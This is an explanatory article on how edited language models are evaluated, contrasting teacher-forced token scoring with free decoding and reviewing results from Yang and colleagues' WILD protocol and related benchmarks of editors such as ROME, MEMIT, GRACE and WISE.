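# Teacher-forced scoring versus free decoding in the evaluation of edited language models

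## Editing a fact in a language model and checking the result

Model editing, or knowledge editing, changes a particular fact in a trained language model without retraining it. After the edit, the model should answer one question and its rewordings differently, and behave as before on everything else. Researchers have checked this in two ways. For years most of them fed the model the correct answer piece by piece and counted how many of its predictions matched. Since 2024 several groups have let the edited model write its own answer, and they find much lower success. The two checks differ in whether each prediction is based on the correct answer so far or on what the model has already written.

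### How a language model writes an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is often one token, while a rare name splits into several. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) points out, for example, that GPT reliably predicts "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is located in the city of".

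Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer. The distribution for the i-th answer token is then

p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁),

which is to say the probability of yᵢ given the prompt and every answer token before it. The probability of a complete answer is the product of these terms, one for each token.

A distribution is not yet text, since something has to pick a token from it. The simplest rule is greedy decoding: take the most probable token, add it to the input, compute the next distribution and repeat. Take the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?", whose answer is Horacio Coppola, and suppose that the model's vocabulary splits the name into four tokens. A model that has the fact right would go through these steps:

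| Step | Input | Most probable next token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the question | Hor |
| 2 | the question, then "Hor" | acio |
| 3 | the question, then "Horacio" | Cop |
| 4 | the question, then "Horacio Cop" | pola |
| 5 | the question, then "Horacio Coppola" | end-of-text marker |

The fifth step is easy to overlook. Even after the name is complete, the output continues until the model produces a stop token, such as the end-of-text marker, or another sign that the researcher chose in advance. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the main source of the lower success figures, also treats a full stop or a line break as the end of an answer.

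Now suppose "Hans" scores slightly higher than "Hor" at step 1. The input at step 2 then contains "Hans", and the model completes a name that begins with it, even if it would have completed "Horacio Coppola" after "Hor". This kind of generation, in which the model's input is only the prompt and its own earlier output, is called free decoding. Yang and colleagues use a variant called greedy decoding.

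### Teacher forcing as a way to train

Training uses the same distributions, but the input at each position contains the true preceding tokens from an existing text, regardless of what the model would have written. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make the true next token more probable. Ronald Williams and David Zipser described this technique in 1989 and called it teacher forcing. They worked with recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, and replaced the network's actual output with the desired output before the next step.

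For an answer of n tokens, the quantity that training reduces is the average

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁),

where the y's are the tokens of the correct answer. Researchers call it the cross-entropy loss, and *KLOD* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning as an editing method, gives it in essentially this form. The loss is small when each correct token is probable given the correct tokens before it. It also keeps falling as those probabilities approach 1, so, as *KLOD* points out, it goes on rewarding a stronger prediction long after the answer has become likely enough.

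Teacher forcing makes training stable because it stops early mistakes from spreading. A model predicts badly at the start of training, and if its predictions were fed back into the input, it would learn to continue nonsense at most later positions. With the true tokens as input, each position gives a useful training signal however poor the previous prediction was. Yang and colleagues, who argue against teacher forcing in tests, accept that it helps to stabilise training.

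Teacher forcing also makes training fast. The input at position 40 does not depend on the model's output at position 39, so every input is available from the start. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each prediction uses only the text before it, so one pass through the network computes the predictions for the whole text in parallel. Free decoding has to run one step at a time, because step 3 in the table needs the result of step 2.

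### What an editor does to the model

A language model learns the errors in its training data along with the facts, and some of those facts later go out of date. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 2019 model that still assigns a higher probability to Theresa May than to Boris Johnson when asked for the British prime minister. Retraining would fix this, but it is expensive. Training LLaMA took 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors and cost more than $2.4 million, according to *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022). Editing is meant to be a cheaper fix. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) lists uses that include adding new facts, correcting old ones and erasing private details such as a home address.

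Most work on model editing treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Michael Jordan, plays the sport, basketball). An edit replaces the object, for example with baseball. The text of the new object is the gold answer, and testers score the edited model's output against it. Seven editing methods recur in the literature on evaluation, and they differ mainly in where they put the new fact.

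The simplest editing method is FT-M, a form of fine-tuning (further training on a small amount of new data). It trains one layer's feed-forward block, which many researchers regard as a store of facts, and applies the cross-entropy loss only to the answer tokens. Zhang and colleagues introduced it to fix an older variant, FT-L, which was designed to raise the probability of all the answer's tokens from a single position. MEND, developed by Mitchell and colleagues, also starts from the fine-tuning gradient, but it uses small auxiliary networks, trained beforehand, to turn the gradient for one correction into a more targeted change of the weights.

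ROME, from Meng, Bau and colleagues, treats a feed-forward matrix W as a lookup table in which a vector for the subject (the key) retrieves a vector for what the model has stored about it (the value). It computes the subject's key k\* and searches for a value v\* that makes the model produce the new object. It then makes a rank-one change to W, a very restricted update, so that the new matrix turns k\* into v\* while interfering as little as possible with other keys. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presents MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers and solves for many facts at once. The paper reports inserting 10,000 facts into the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds one step to this procedure. Before changing the weights, it projects the change so that it has no effect on a large sample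 of keys for knowledge the model should keep. If K₀ is the matrix of those keys and Δ′ is the projected change, then Δ′K₀ = 0, so those keys retrieve the same values as before.

GRACE and WISE leave the model's original weights unchanged. GRACE (Hartvigsen and colleagues) attaches a codebook to one layer. Each entry stores the internal vector from a prompt the model got wrong, along with a replacement vector. GRACE uses the replacement only when a new input's vector is close enough to the stored one. WISE (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) copies a feed-forward matrix, writes the edits into the copy and uses a router to decide whether each query goes to the copy or the original.

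ROME and MEMIT both optimise the probability of a given target string. ROME's search for v\* minimises, over a set of short random prefixes, the average of

−log P(o\* | prefix + prompt),

where o\* is the new object, together with a second term that keeps the model's general description of the subject from drifting. MEMIT minimises the same kind of average. When o\* has several tokens, the logarithm of its probability is a sum of terms like those in the training loss, each of which takes the earlier tokens of o\* as given. The optimisation therefore runs under teacher forcing. FT-M, MEND, GRACE and WISE likewise train on the probability of the desired answer. This is a natural choice, since a target string is usually all that the person making the edit has, but it means that no step of the optimisation requires the edited model to write the answer from its own output.

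### What counts as success

Researchers judge an edit mainly by three measures, which the Michael Jordan example from the MEMIT paper illustrates. Reliability is the success rate on the prompts used for the edits, so the model should now complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball". Generalization is the success rate on paraphrases, such as "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" Locality is the degree to which answers to unrelated questions stay unchanged, so the model should still say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball. Some papers use the names efficacy, paraphrase score and specificity for roughly the same measures.

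He, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, write reliability as the average over all edits of

𝟙{ argmax_y f(y | x) = gold answer },

where f is the edited model and the expression in braces counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if not. Generalization has the same formula with paraphrases in place of x. For locality, He and colleagues compare the edited model's answer with that of the unedited model, so an answer that was wrong before the edit should stay wrong in the same way.

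The formula does not specify how to compute the argmax over all possible answers. There are far too many answers to try, so a tester has to use a procedure that works token by token. The tester can give the model the gold answer's earlier tokens and check its top prediction at each position, or decode greedily and read the output. Papers that give the same definition of reliability can therefore report quite different quantities.

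Results also depend on how many edits the model has received. In single editing, the researcher applies one edit, tests the model and restores the original before the next edit. In sequential editing, also known as lifelong editing, the edits accumulate in the same model, and the final test covers early edits as well as the latest. Sequential editing is closer to the way a deployed model would need to be corrected, and it is harder because a later edit can undo an earlier one.

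Three datasets supply most of the test questions:

- zsRE goes back to Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017), who recast relation extraction as question answering in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*; editing researchers pair its questions with paraphrases and unrelated questions.
- CounterFact, which Meng, Bau and colleagues built to test ROME, has 21,919 records with false statements that a model at first rates as much less likely than the true ones.
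- QAEdit, from Yang and colleagues, contains 19,249 questions from three established question-answering collections, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

Freely decoded answers are hard to score because a model may phrase the right answer differently or surround it with other text. Many evaluations therefore use a model judge, a second language model that is given the question, the gold answer and the output, to classify the output as correct or incorrect. Yang and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

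Yang and colleagues tested six editors (all of the above except AlphaEdit). With single edits and teacher forcing, where the tester feeds the model the answer, the editors average about 96% reliability on each of the three datasets. This score does not measure how often an edited model gives the answer unaided.

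## How teacher-forced scoring works and how it became standard

Model-editing papers use two teacher-forced scores. On zsRE and similar question-answering data, researchers usually report the match ratio, which is the share of tokens in the gold answer that the edited model predicts correctly. On CounterFact, they usually compare the probabilities of the new and old answers. Both scores take the gold answer as input, and neither requires the model to generate text.

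### The match ratio

Write y\*₁ … y\*_L for the tokens of the gold answer. At each position i, the tester gives the edited model the prompt x and the gold tokens before that position, takes the most probable next token and checks whether it is y\*ᵢ. The match ratio is

(1/L) Σᵢ 𝟙{ argmax_v p(v | x, y\*₁ … y\*ᵢ₋₁) = y\*ᵢ },

where v ranges over the vocabulary. Researchers average this number over all edits and report the result as reliability. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) is unusually explicit about it, with a formula that includes the gold tokens and a description of the score as per-token success under teacher forcing.

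Yang and colleagues illustrate the score with the question of who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy". The gold answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad", and their illustration treats each word as one token:

| Position | Input after the question | Prediction | Gold token | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (nothing) | Beyoncé | BC | no |
| 2 | BC | Jean | Jean | yes |
| 3 | BC Jean | is | and | no |
| 4 | BC Jean and | Toby | Toby | yes |
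| 5 | BC Jean and Toby | Gad | Gad | yes |

Three of the five predictions match, so the score is 3/5. The predictions read downwards as "Beyoncé Jean is Toby Gad", but the model never wrote that string. It predicted each word from a different input, and the tester replaced every wrong word before requesting the next one. The model's real answer begins with "Beyoncé", which is already wrong. At position 5, the input contains everything except the second songwriter's surname.

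When the model in the illustration decodes freely, it writes "Beyoncé is the writer" and then an end-of-text marker. A model judge compares this with the gold answer and gives it 0. This test follows WILD, the evaluation protocol that Yang and colleagues propose. In WILD, a short instruction precedes the question, the model generates text until it reaches a natural stop, and the tester scores the output with a model judge or by exact match (1 if the whole string equals the gold answer, otherwise 0).

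The gap between 3/5 and 0 therefore has more than one cause. One is partial credit, which a tester could remove while keeping teacher forcing. If all five positions had to match, the teacher-forced score here would also be 0. Separately, the supplied tokens can turn a failure at a later position into a success. The gold answer also fixes how many positions the tester checks, so the tester can't see whether the model would have stopped after "Gad".

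Even an unedited model can score fairly well on this measure. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an unedited Llama 3 model scored about 46% with teacher forcing and 18% when it had to produce the exact answer itself. A match ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the same model's score before the edit.

### Comparing two probabilities

Meng and colleagues introduced the second score along with CounterFact. With o_old for the true object in a record and o_new for the false one that the edit should install, the edit succeeds if

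P(o_new | x) > P(o_old | x).

The efficacy score is the share of records that pass. For generalization, Meng and colleagues apply the same inequality to two paraphrases per record. For locality, they reverse the inequality on ten prompts about related subjects for which the old object is still true. Many papers rank editors by the overall score, which is the harmonic mean of the three shares.

The tester computes both probabilities under teacher forcing, multiplying the token probabilities of each answer. Both answers come from the dataset, so the calculation doesn't depend on what the model would generate on its own. Suppose that after the Michael Jordan edit the model gives "baseball" a probability of 4%, "basketball" 3% and "football" 30%. The edit counts as a success because "baseball" is more probable than "basketball", although greedy decoding would produce "football". *Joint Knowledge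 Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* calls this criterion more lenient than the token-by-token check used on zsRE.

Because a win can be narrow, Meng and colleagues also reported the average difference between the two probabilities. In their tests on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, MEND won 99.1% of the comparisons on the edit prompts and ROME won 100%, but the new answer's average lead was 71 percentage points for MEND and 98 for ROME. On paraphrases, MEND won 65% of the comparisons with an average lead of only 12 points, while ROME won 96% with a lead of 63. The size of the lead therefore gives information about an edit that the headline score omits, but even a large lead over the old answer does not show what a complete free answer would look like.

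### How the practice spread

Early editing research also used free decoding. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) generated question-answering predictions with beam search, a kind of free decoding that keeps several candidate outputs at once. They observed that a slight change in the weights could completely alter those predictions. Teacher forcing suppresses much of this sensitivity because early mistakes cannot affect later tokens.

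Scoring with the answer supplied is probably older than ROME. The code repository *MEND* (Mitchell, 2022) contains a fine-tuning baseline that computes an edit's loss and accuracy in the same pass through the network, with the correct answer as the label. After each step, the fine-tuning loop checks whether this accuracy has reached 1. In code like this, training already computes everything needed for teacher-forced accuracy.

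Yang and colleagues trace the later history through three pieces of software. ROME's evaluation script for zsRE puts tokens of the target answer into the test prompts. IKE, a 2023 editor, does not change the model's weights but supplies the new fact and some worked examples in the prompt. Its code places the target after those examples and the question. The toolkit EasyEdit also appends the target to the prompt. They argue that later work, including the WISE paper, inherited the procedure inadvertently. When they checked in May 2025, the current versions of the ROME and IKE scripts still used it.

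EasyEdit probably did the most to make teacher-forced scoring routine. It is a Python package, first released in July 2023, that provides one interface for many editors and tests them with the same functions. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded 2,182 stars and 267 forks for it in April 2025. According to the documentation page *Evaluate*, by ZJUNLP, the group behind the toolkit, the test for reliability and generalization finds the most probable token at each position, compares these tokens with the ground truth, and averages the results. For locality, the functions compare the tokens before and after the edit.

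A researcher with a new editor could therefore install EasyEdit, run the older editors as baselines and get teacher-forced scores for everything without deciding how to decode. The toolkit's front page also lists reliability scores for new editors to beat. On zsRE with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, these are 92% for ROME, 93% for MEMIT, 94% for MEND and 100% for IKE.

The published formulas made teacher forcing hard to notice. For accuracy on zsRE, the ROME paper and *CollabEdit* (2024), which is about combining edits from several parties, give the same kind of argmax over whole answers that He and colleagues use for reliability. These formulas don't show that the gold tokens are part of the input, so someone who read only the papers could easily have believed that the edited models had answered the questions on their own.

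By 2025 teacher-forced scoring was close to universal. A table by He and colleagues lists the experimental settings behind 12 editing methods, including whether the original tests used autoregressive generation instead of teacher forcing. Only the tests of ICE did. ICE is an in-context method, which states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The other 11 methods, which include every one in the table that changes or adds weights, are ROME, MEMIT, PMET, RECT, AlphaEdit, FT-L, MEND, AdaLoRA, WISE, IKE and GRACE.

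A paper with a cross in that column may still have examined the model's own text. Meng and colleagues had edited models write passages and measured how repetitive the text was and how closely its vocabulary resembled that of reference texts about subjects with the new property. They also asked 15 volunteers to compare passages from models edited with ROME and with a constrained form of fine-tuning, across 50 inserted facts. The volunteers picked ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as the fine-tuned model's, but they found it somewhat less fluent. These checks used free decoding, but their results were not part of the success rate that later papers compared.

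### Why researchers kept using it

Teacher forcing became standard partly because it takes less compute than free decoding. The zsRE test set in the ROME paper has 10,000 records with three prompts each, so there are 30,000 answers to score for every editor and every model. Teacher forcing needs one forward pass per answer, while free decoding needs one per generated token. An edited model that fails to stop will keep generating up to the tester's limit. Gu and colleagues note that evaluation templates often set this limit at 512 tokens, although the answers in most editing datasets have fewer than five.

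Teacher forcing also spares the tester from deciding where an answer ends and how to judge it. The number of positions is fixed in advance, and each prediction can be compared directly with its gold token. With free decoding, exact match marks a correct answer wrong if it uses a synonym or different formatting, while a model judge costs money and, as Gu and colleagues point out, its verdicts can change with the wording of its instructions. A teacher-forced score has neither problem and is the same each time it is calculated on the same model.

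Papers also use teacher-forced scoring to keep their results comparable with earlier work. *CollabEdit* reports the same three zsRE measures as the MEMIT paper "for the sake of consistency". This is sensible for any single paper, since a new editor's score means little next to baselines measured differently. But it also makes the standard difficult to leave, because anyone who switches to free decoding has to rerun all the older editors and will probably report lower scores than competing papers.

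Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for understanding where a model stores facts, and said explicitly that they did not intend it as a practical method for large-scale training. Comparing probabilities is a reasonable way to test whether a change to one layer shifts a prediction towards a chosen object. But people later began to read the same scores as evidence that editing could repair deployed models. The relevant measure for that use is how often the user gets the right answer.

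### Early doubts and current practice

Two papers from early 2024 gave reasons to distrust the standard tests, although neither isolated teacher forcing as the cause. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) suspected that edits in zsRE's question format taught models to answer a question without changing the underlying fact. They retested facts that had counted as successful edits, this time as sentences to complete. In one case, a GPT-2 XL model edited with ROME answered "1904" when asked for Martha Neumark's date of birth, but did not produce the edited fact when prompted with "Martha Neumark was born on". Of the retested facts, 70% failed the completion test.

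Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, tested edited models on much longer outputs. They objected that the field judged editors almost entirely by the next few tokens after a short prompt, even though people often use language models to write paragraphs. In their test, an edit might change the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. The edited model then writes one article about the tower and another about the Champ de Mars, the park where the tower actually stands. A classifier trained on GPT-4 ratings scores the articles for agreement with the edit, agreement with other facts, contradictions and general quality.

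The standard short tests predicted these ratings poorly. Their correlation with how well an article reflected the edit was between 0.1 and 0.17, and their correlation with factual and internal consistency was close to zero. One edited model, for example, wrote that Nintendo created the iPod and, in the next sentence, that Apple did. That answer would pass a test that ends after the first few tokens.

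These correlations may understate the true relationship because the ratings are noisy. Rosati and colleagues validated the classifier against a small survey of graduate students whose agreement was low (0.35 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). The study is good evidence that a high short-form score does not guarantee a good article. But because the articles differ from the short tests in length and task as well as in decoding, we can't use the study to determine how much of the short-form score comes from the gold tokens in the input.

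The tools began to change in 2025. In January the EasyEdit team switched the evaluation of CKnowEdit, its dataset of Chinese-language knowledge, to a model judge because it considered this closer to real use. On 4 March it added the evaluation of Yang and colleagues to the main toolkit, so that users can let the edited model answer freely and have a judge assess the result. The new evaluation has its own script, and users can still choose what the team called the "original token-level teacher-forcing paradigm" in its release note. Later that year, a benchmark by He and colleagues used free decoding throughout.

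Papers that introduce new editors have been slower to move away from teacher forcing. In April 2026 Gu and colleagues still described it as widely adopted in editing evaluations, citing the papers on AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit as examples. EasyEdit added UltraEdit in June 2025, three months after the toolkit gained a way to test freely generated answers. Gu and colleagues' own study reports results with teacher forcing, without it and from a model judge, so readers can see how much an editor's score depends on the scoring method.

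## What edited models score when they answer freely

Yang and colleagues (ACL, July 2025) measured the gap most directly by scoring the same edited models both ways. On QAEdit questions, Llama-2-7b-chat edited with six different methods averaged 96.8% under teacher forcing and 38.5% when it wrote its own answers. The abstract presents 96.8% as the level reported in earlier work, but it is also the average of the study's own teacher-forced scores, so the two figures are directly comparable.

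### The questions and the protocol

Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether an editor can correct a model's mistakes on ordinary questions. CounterFact is unsuitable for this because its edits install false statements, so they built QAEdit from three collections of questions with true answers: 3,610 from Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google; 11,313 from TriviaQA, a quiz collection; and 4,326 from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short but difficult factual questions.

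Collections like these lack some of the fields that editing methods need. ROME and MEMIT, for example, need the subject of each question to be marked. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify the subject and paraphrase each question, and they took an unrelated question from zsRE to test locality. The record about Grete Stern's husband has the paraphrase "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" and an unrelated question about a clock tower in London.

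For each model, the dataset was filtered to keep only the questions that the model had answered wrongly before any edit. These made up about two thirds of the dataset for Llama-2-7b-chat (12,715 questions) and a little over half for Mistral-7b (10,213) and Llama-3-8b (10,467). Since the unedited model scores roughly zero on these questions, a free-decoding reliability of 58% means that the editor fixed about 58% of the errors.

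WILD differs from the older protocol in four components:

| Component | Older protocol | WILD |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | the bare question, as in the edit | an instruction, then the question |
| Decoding | teacher forcing | free decoding (greedy) |
| Truncation | at the gold answer's length | natural stopping |
| Metric | match ratio | model judge or exact match |

The WILD settings follow a standard software package for testing language models on questions, so edited models get the same kind of test as unedited ones. The older protocol uses the gold answer for both decoding and truncation, but someone asking a deployed model a question does not have that answer.

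### Results for single edits

Yang and colleagues ran the six editors through EasyEdit, using a corrected version of ROME that computes the subject's key consistently. For Llama-2-7b-chat on QAEdit, they obtained these scores (in per cent):

| Editor | Reliability, older protocol | Reliability, WILD | Generalization, older protocol | Generalization, WILD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 61.1 | 96.6 | 56.0 |
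| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 | 74.4 | 41.1 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 | 79.1 | 45.0 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 | 90.0 | 32.8 |
| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 | 87.7 | 12.2 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 | 38.3 | 8.7 |

The older, teacher-forced protocol puts all six editors within about seven points on reliability. Under WILD, the gap between the best and worst editors is 60 points, and WISE and GRACE drop from second and third place to the bottom two. A researcher choosing an editor by its teacher-forced score could easily have picked one of the two that do worst when the edited model answers freely.

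Without those two editors, the WILD average for this model rises from 38.5% to 52%. ROME and MEMIT together average about 60% on QAEdit across the three models, compared with 92% under the older protocol. They therefore repair more than half of the errors, a much higher share than the 38.5% average.

Under WILD, GRACE scores higher on paraphrases (8.7%) than on the questions used for the edits (1.2%), and the same happens with the other two models. This is probably because GRACE's edits rarely take effect under WILD, which leaves both scores close to those of an unedited model. Yang and colleagues selected questions that the unedited model got wrong, but it may still get some of the paraphrases right. If so, the other editors' generalization scores also include several points that did not come from the edits.

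### The same drop on older datasets

If QAEdit's questions were the main problem, the scores on zsRE and CounterFact should have held up. Yang and colleagues therefore ran the same comparison on 10,000 records from each. These are the averages over all the editors and models, again in per cent:

| Dataset | Reliability, older protocol | Reliability, WILD | Generalization, older protocol | Generalization, WILD |
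|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.6 | 43.8 | 79.2 | 40.0 |
| CounterFact | 96.5 | 55.7 | 40.5 | 28.3 |
| QAEdit | 95.6 | 38.9 | 77.9 | 35.1 |

Switching from the older protocol to WILD lowers reliability by 41 to 57 points, depending on the dataset. Under WILD, QAEdit scores 5 points below zsRE and 17 below CounterFact, while under the older protocol the three are within a point of each other. QAEdit is somewhat harder than the other two, but most of the drop would have appeared without it.

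The averages combine very different results. MEMIT on Mistral-7b loses only 7.5 points on CounterFact, from 96.2% to 88.7%, while GRACE on Llama-3-8b falls from 100% to 0.8% on the same dataset. MEND's WILD score on zsRE is 29% with Llama-2-7b-chat and 72% with Mistral-7b, so a method's score on one model does not reliably predict its score on another.

Yang and colleagues write that the reliability and generalization of GRACE and WISE drop below 5%. Their results support this for GRACE's reliability, which never exceeds 3.6%, but not for WISE. WISE reaches 52.1% reliability on CounterFact with Llama-2-7b-chat and falls below 5% in only two of the nine combinations of model and dataset, both with Mistral-7b. WISE is still a weak editor under WILD, but it works far more often than GRACE.

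Free answers sometimes score higher. On CounterFact paraphrases, five combinations of editor and model do slightly better under WILD than under the older protocol. ROME on Llama-3-8b, for example, rises from 42% to 49%. A plausible reason is that the older protocol, though generous in most respects, can be too strict about where an answer starts. Its match ratio requires the gold answer to begin at the first position, whereas a judge can accept one that begins a few words in.

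### The controlled study and the effect of the prompt

These results combine the effects of four changes. To separate them, Yang and colleagues ran a controlled study on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 randomly chosen QAEdit questions. They tested five editors and left out MEND because it does not work with that model. In each comparison, they varied one component and held the other three fixed.

The comparisons could not all hold the same three settings fixed, because some combinations are impossible. Teacher forcing determines the number of positions in advance, and the match ratio needs an output exactly as long as the gold answer, so neither works with natural stopping. Each comparison therefore measures the effect of one component under particular settings of the others, and the separate effects may not add up to the whole drop.

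In the controlled study, ROME scores 55.6% on the 3,000 questions with all four WILD settings in place, but it scores 69.1% with the same model in the main experiment. Random sampling could account for a difference of a point or two, but not thirteen, and Yang and colleagues do not explain the gap. It is therefore safer to compare scores within the controlled study than to compare them with the main results.

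The prompt is the first component. Under the older protocol, the tester uses exactly the question that the editor used for the edit. WILD adds the line "Please answer the question:" and marks the question and the place for the answer with "Q:" and "A:". Yang and colleagues compared the two prompts while keeping teacher forcing, gold-length truncation and the match ratio. The reliability scores, in per cent, were:

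| Editor | Bare question | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 93.7 |
| ROME | 98.5 | 93.0 |
| MEMIT | 96.5 | 90.7 |
| WISE | 90.8 | 83.8 |
| GRACE | 99.8 | 41.2 |

Yang and colleagues point out that such an instruction usually improves the original Llama-3-8b's answers, so the losses probably come from the edits. An editor that optimises the answer to one exact string may produce a change that depends partly on that string. ROME's random prefixes are meant to reduce this dependence, but ROME still loses 5.5 points here. Teacher forcing probably also hides part of the loss.

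For four of the five editors, the prompt alone lowers the score by between five and seven points, a small part of the total drop. GRACE is the exception, because a few extra words can move the input's internal vector too far from the stored one for the replacement to apply. In *Knowledge Updating?*, He, Song and Sun (2025) measured these distances for paraphrased zsRE questions and concluded that GRACE's original threshold was too small to cover the paraphrases. Raising it to 15 improved results only marginally.

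GRACE's 41.2% with the instruction may not reflect any successful edits. The unedited Llama 3 model that Gu and colleagues tested had a match ratio of about 46%, so partial credit could explain the whole score. Yang and colleagues attribute the collapse of GRACE and WISE mainly to wrong text that follows a correct answer. This can't be the main cause for GRACE under WILD, because GRACE scores only 0.3% when the model answers freely after the instruction, even if the tester cuts the output at the gold answer's length.

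This comparison covers only one short, harmless instruction. Real prompts may include a long conversation, a document or a persona. Yang and colleagues expect these to do more damage but did not test any.

### Benchmarks from a second group

A separate group of researchers in Shanghai, Hangzhou and Singapore also rejected teacher forcing in 2025. In *Knowledge Updating?*, He, Song and Sun tested ten editors with free decoding and counted an answer as correct if the gold answer appeared in the first 30 tokens. A follow-up by He and colleagues covered 12 editors, three instruction-tuned models and one reasoning model. It limited ordinary answers to 50 tokens and used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model, as the judge. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) extended that benchmark to larger models and more edit counts.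 They checked 250 of the judge's verdicts by hand and agreed with 96% of them.

Guoxiu He, Xin Song and Aixin Sun co-wrote all three papers, and the 2026 paper repeats many of the 2025 results. The papers are best treated as one body of evidence, independent of the work by Yang and colleagues.

All three papers compare the editors with Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), a retrieval baseline that leaves the model unchanged. SCR stores the new facts as ordinary text. When a question arrives, a search program finds the stored facts most similar to it, and the language model selects the relevant one, or none if none applies. The chosen fact then goes into the prompt with the question. Unlike SCR, the in-context editors IKE and ICE receive the right fact directly in these tests, which He and colleagues consider unrealistic.

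For runs of one, ten and 100 edits, He and colleagues took the first 100 facts in the dataset. They edited each fact into a fresh model, then edited the facts in ten groups of ten, and finally put all 100 into one model. Ren and colleagues report the following reliability scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a dash where they give no figure:

| Method | 1 edit | 10 edits | 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
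| ROME | 80% | 73% | 0–6% |
| MEMIT | 79% | 74% | 62–70% |
| AlphaEdit | 83% | 83% | 79–84% |
| SCR | – | 97% | 95% |

The ranges at 100 edits come from a separate test in which Ren and colleagues split the facts by how confident the model was about them. Differences of a few points between editors mean little with so few facts. But ROME's decline is much too large to be noise, and it starts early, with a score of 43% after 20 edits and 2% after 50.

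The single-edit scores agree closely with those of Yang and colleagues, who found 82% for ROME and 80% for MEMIT on zsRE with Llama-3-8b. This agreement is reassuring because the two groups used different judges, output limits and versions of Llama 3. It also confirms that the size of the drop depends on the test. On zsRE with a recent model, ROME and MEMIT lose less than 20 points from their near-perfect scores when edits are made one at a time.

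AlphaEdit's strong result is less reliable. Ren and colleagues found that its single-edit score on the full zsRE set with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct varied between 65% and 87% depending on one setting, the strength of a penalty on large weight changes. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, neither value of the setting gave more than about 51%, and after sequential editing the score was zero. Some of the differences between editors in these benchmarks may therefore come from how well the settings suit the model.

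SCR provides a check on the test. If the judge were very strict, or the model couldn't answer questions in the required format, every method would score low. SCR scores 95% to 97%, so the model can pass the test when the new fact is in its prompt. The lower scores of the weight-changing editors must therefore be at least partly due to the edits. Yang and colleagues deliberately left out methods that supply facts in the prompt, so their study has no equivalent check.

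With 100 stored facts, SCR took about 1.7 seconds per question, roughly twice as long as a model edited with AlphaEdit, although AlphaEdit first needed 14 seconds for each edit. Ren and colleagues' claim that SCR outperforms every parameter-editing method in all the conditions they evaluated is true for the average of their four measures, but not for reliability alone. With single edits on Qwen3-14B, ROME scores 68% on reliability and SCR only 49%. SCR then reaches 85% with the whole dataset in memory, which is strange, since finding the right fact should be easier when the memory holds only one.

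### Free decoding is not a single test

Results for the editor GRACE vary widely even among tests that all use free decoding. On zsRE with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, He, Song and Sun report 97% reliability after editing the entire test set, while He and colleagues report 60% for the same dataset and model. Yang and colleagues found 3.6% for single edits on the slightly older Llama-3-8b.

The scoring rules probably explain much of the first difference. A search for the gold answer in the first 30 tokens ignores anything else the model writes, so "Dagobert, no, Clovis" would count as correct if the gold answer were "Dagobert", while a judge reading the whole output could reject it. The instruction keeps GRACE from recognising the question, which fits its much lower score under WILD. If a paper reports "autoregressive" results without giving its prompt and scoring rule, readers can't tell how much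 these affected the scores.

By contrast, SCR's score on the same test rises from 79% with the search for the gold answer to 84% with the judge, perhaps because the judge also accepts correct answers that are worded differently. Changing the free-decoding metric can therefore change the gap between two methods as well as their scores.

### Reasoning models, larger models and events

Reasoning models write out a train of thought before they answer, which gives an edit more chances to fail. He et al. tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 100 zsRE facts, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. After single edits, ROME scored 36%, AlphaEdit 43% and WISE 8%, while SCR scored 85%.

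One edit was meant to make Dagobert the father of Eteocles. The edited model's reasoning began with "Dagobert?", but it dropped that name, placed Eteocles among the kings of the Franks and gave his father as Clovis I. The gold answer was Dagobert, and the father in Greek myth is Oedipus. A teacher-forced test would probably have counted the edit as a success, because it stops at the end of the gold answer and the model produced the right name first. He et al. describe this as a general pattern in which the edit often gets the next token right but the reasoning that follows overrides it.

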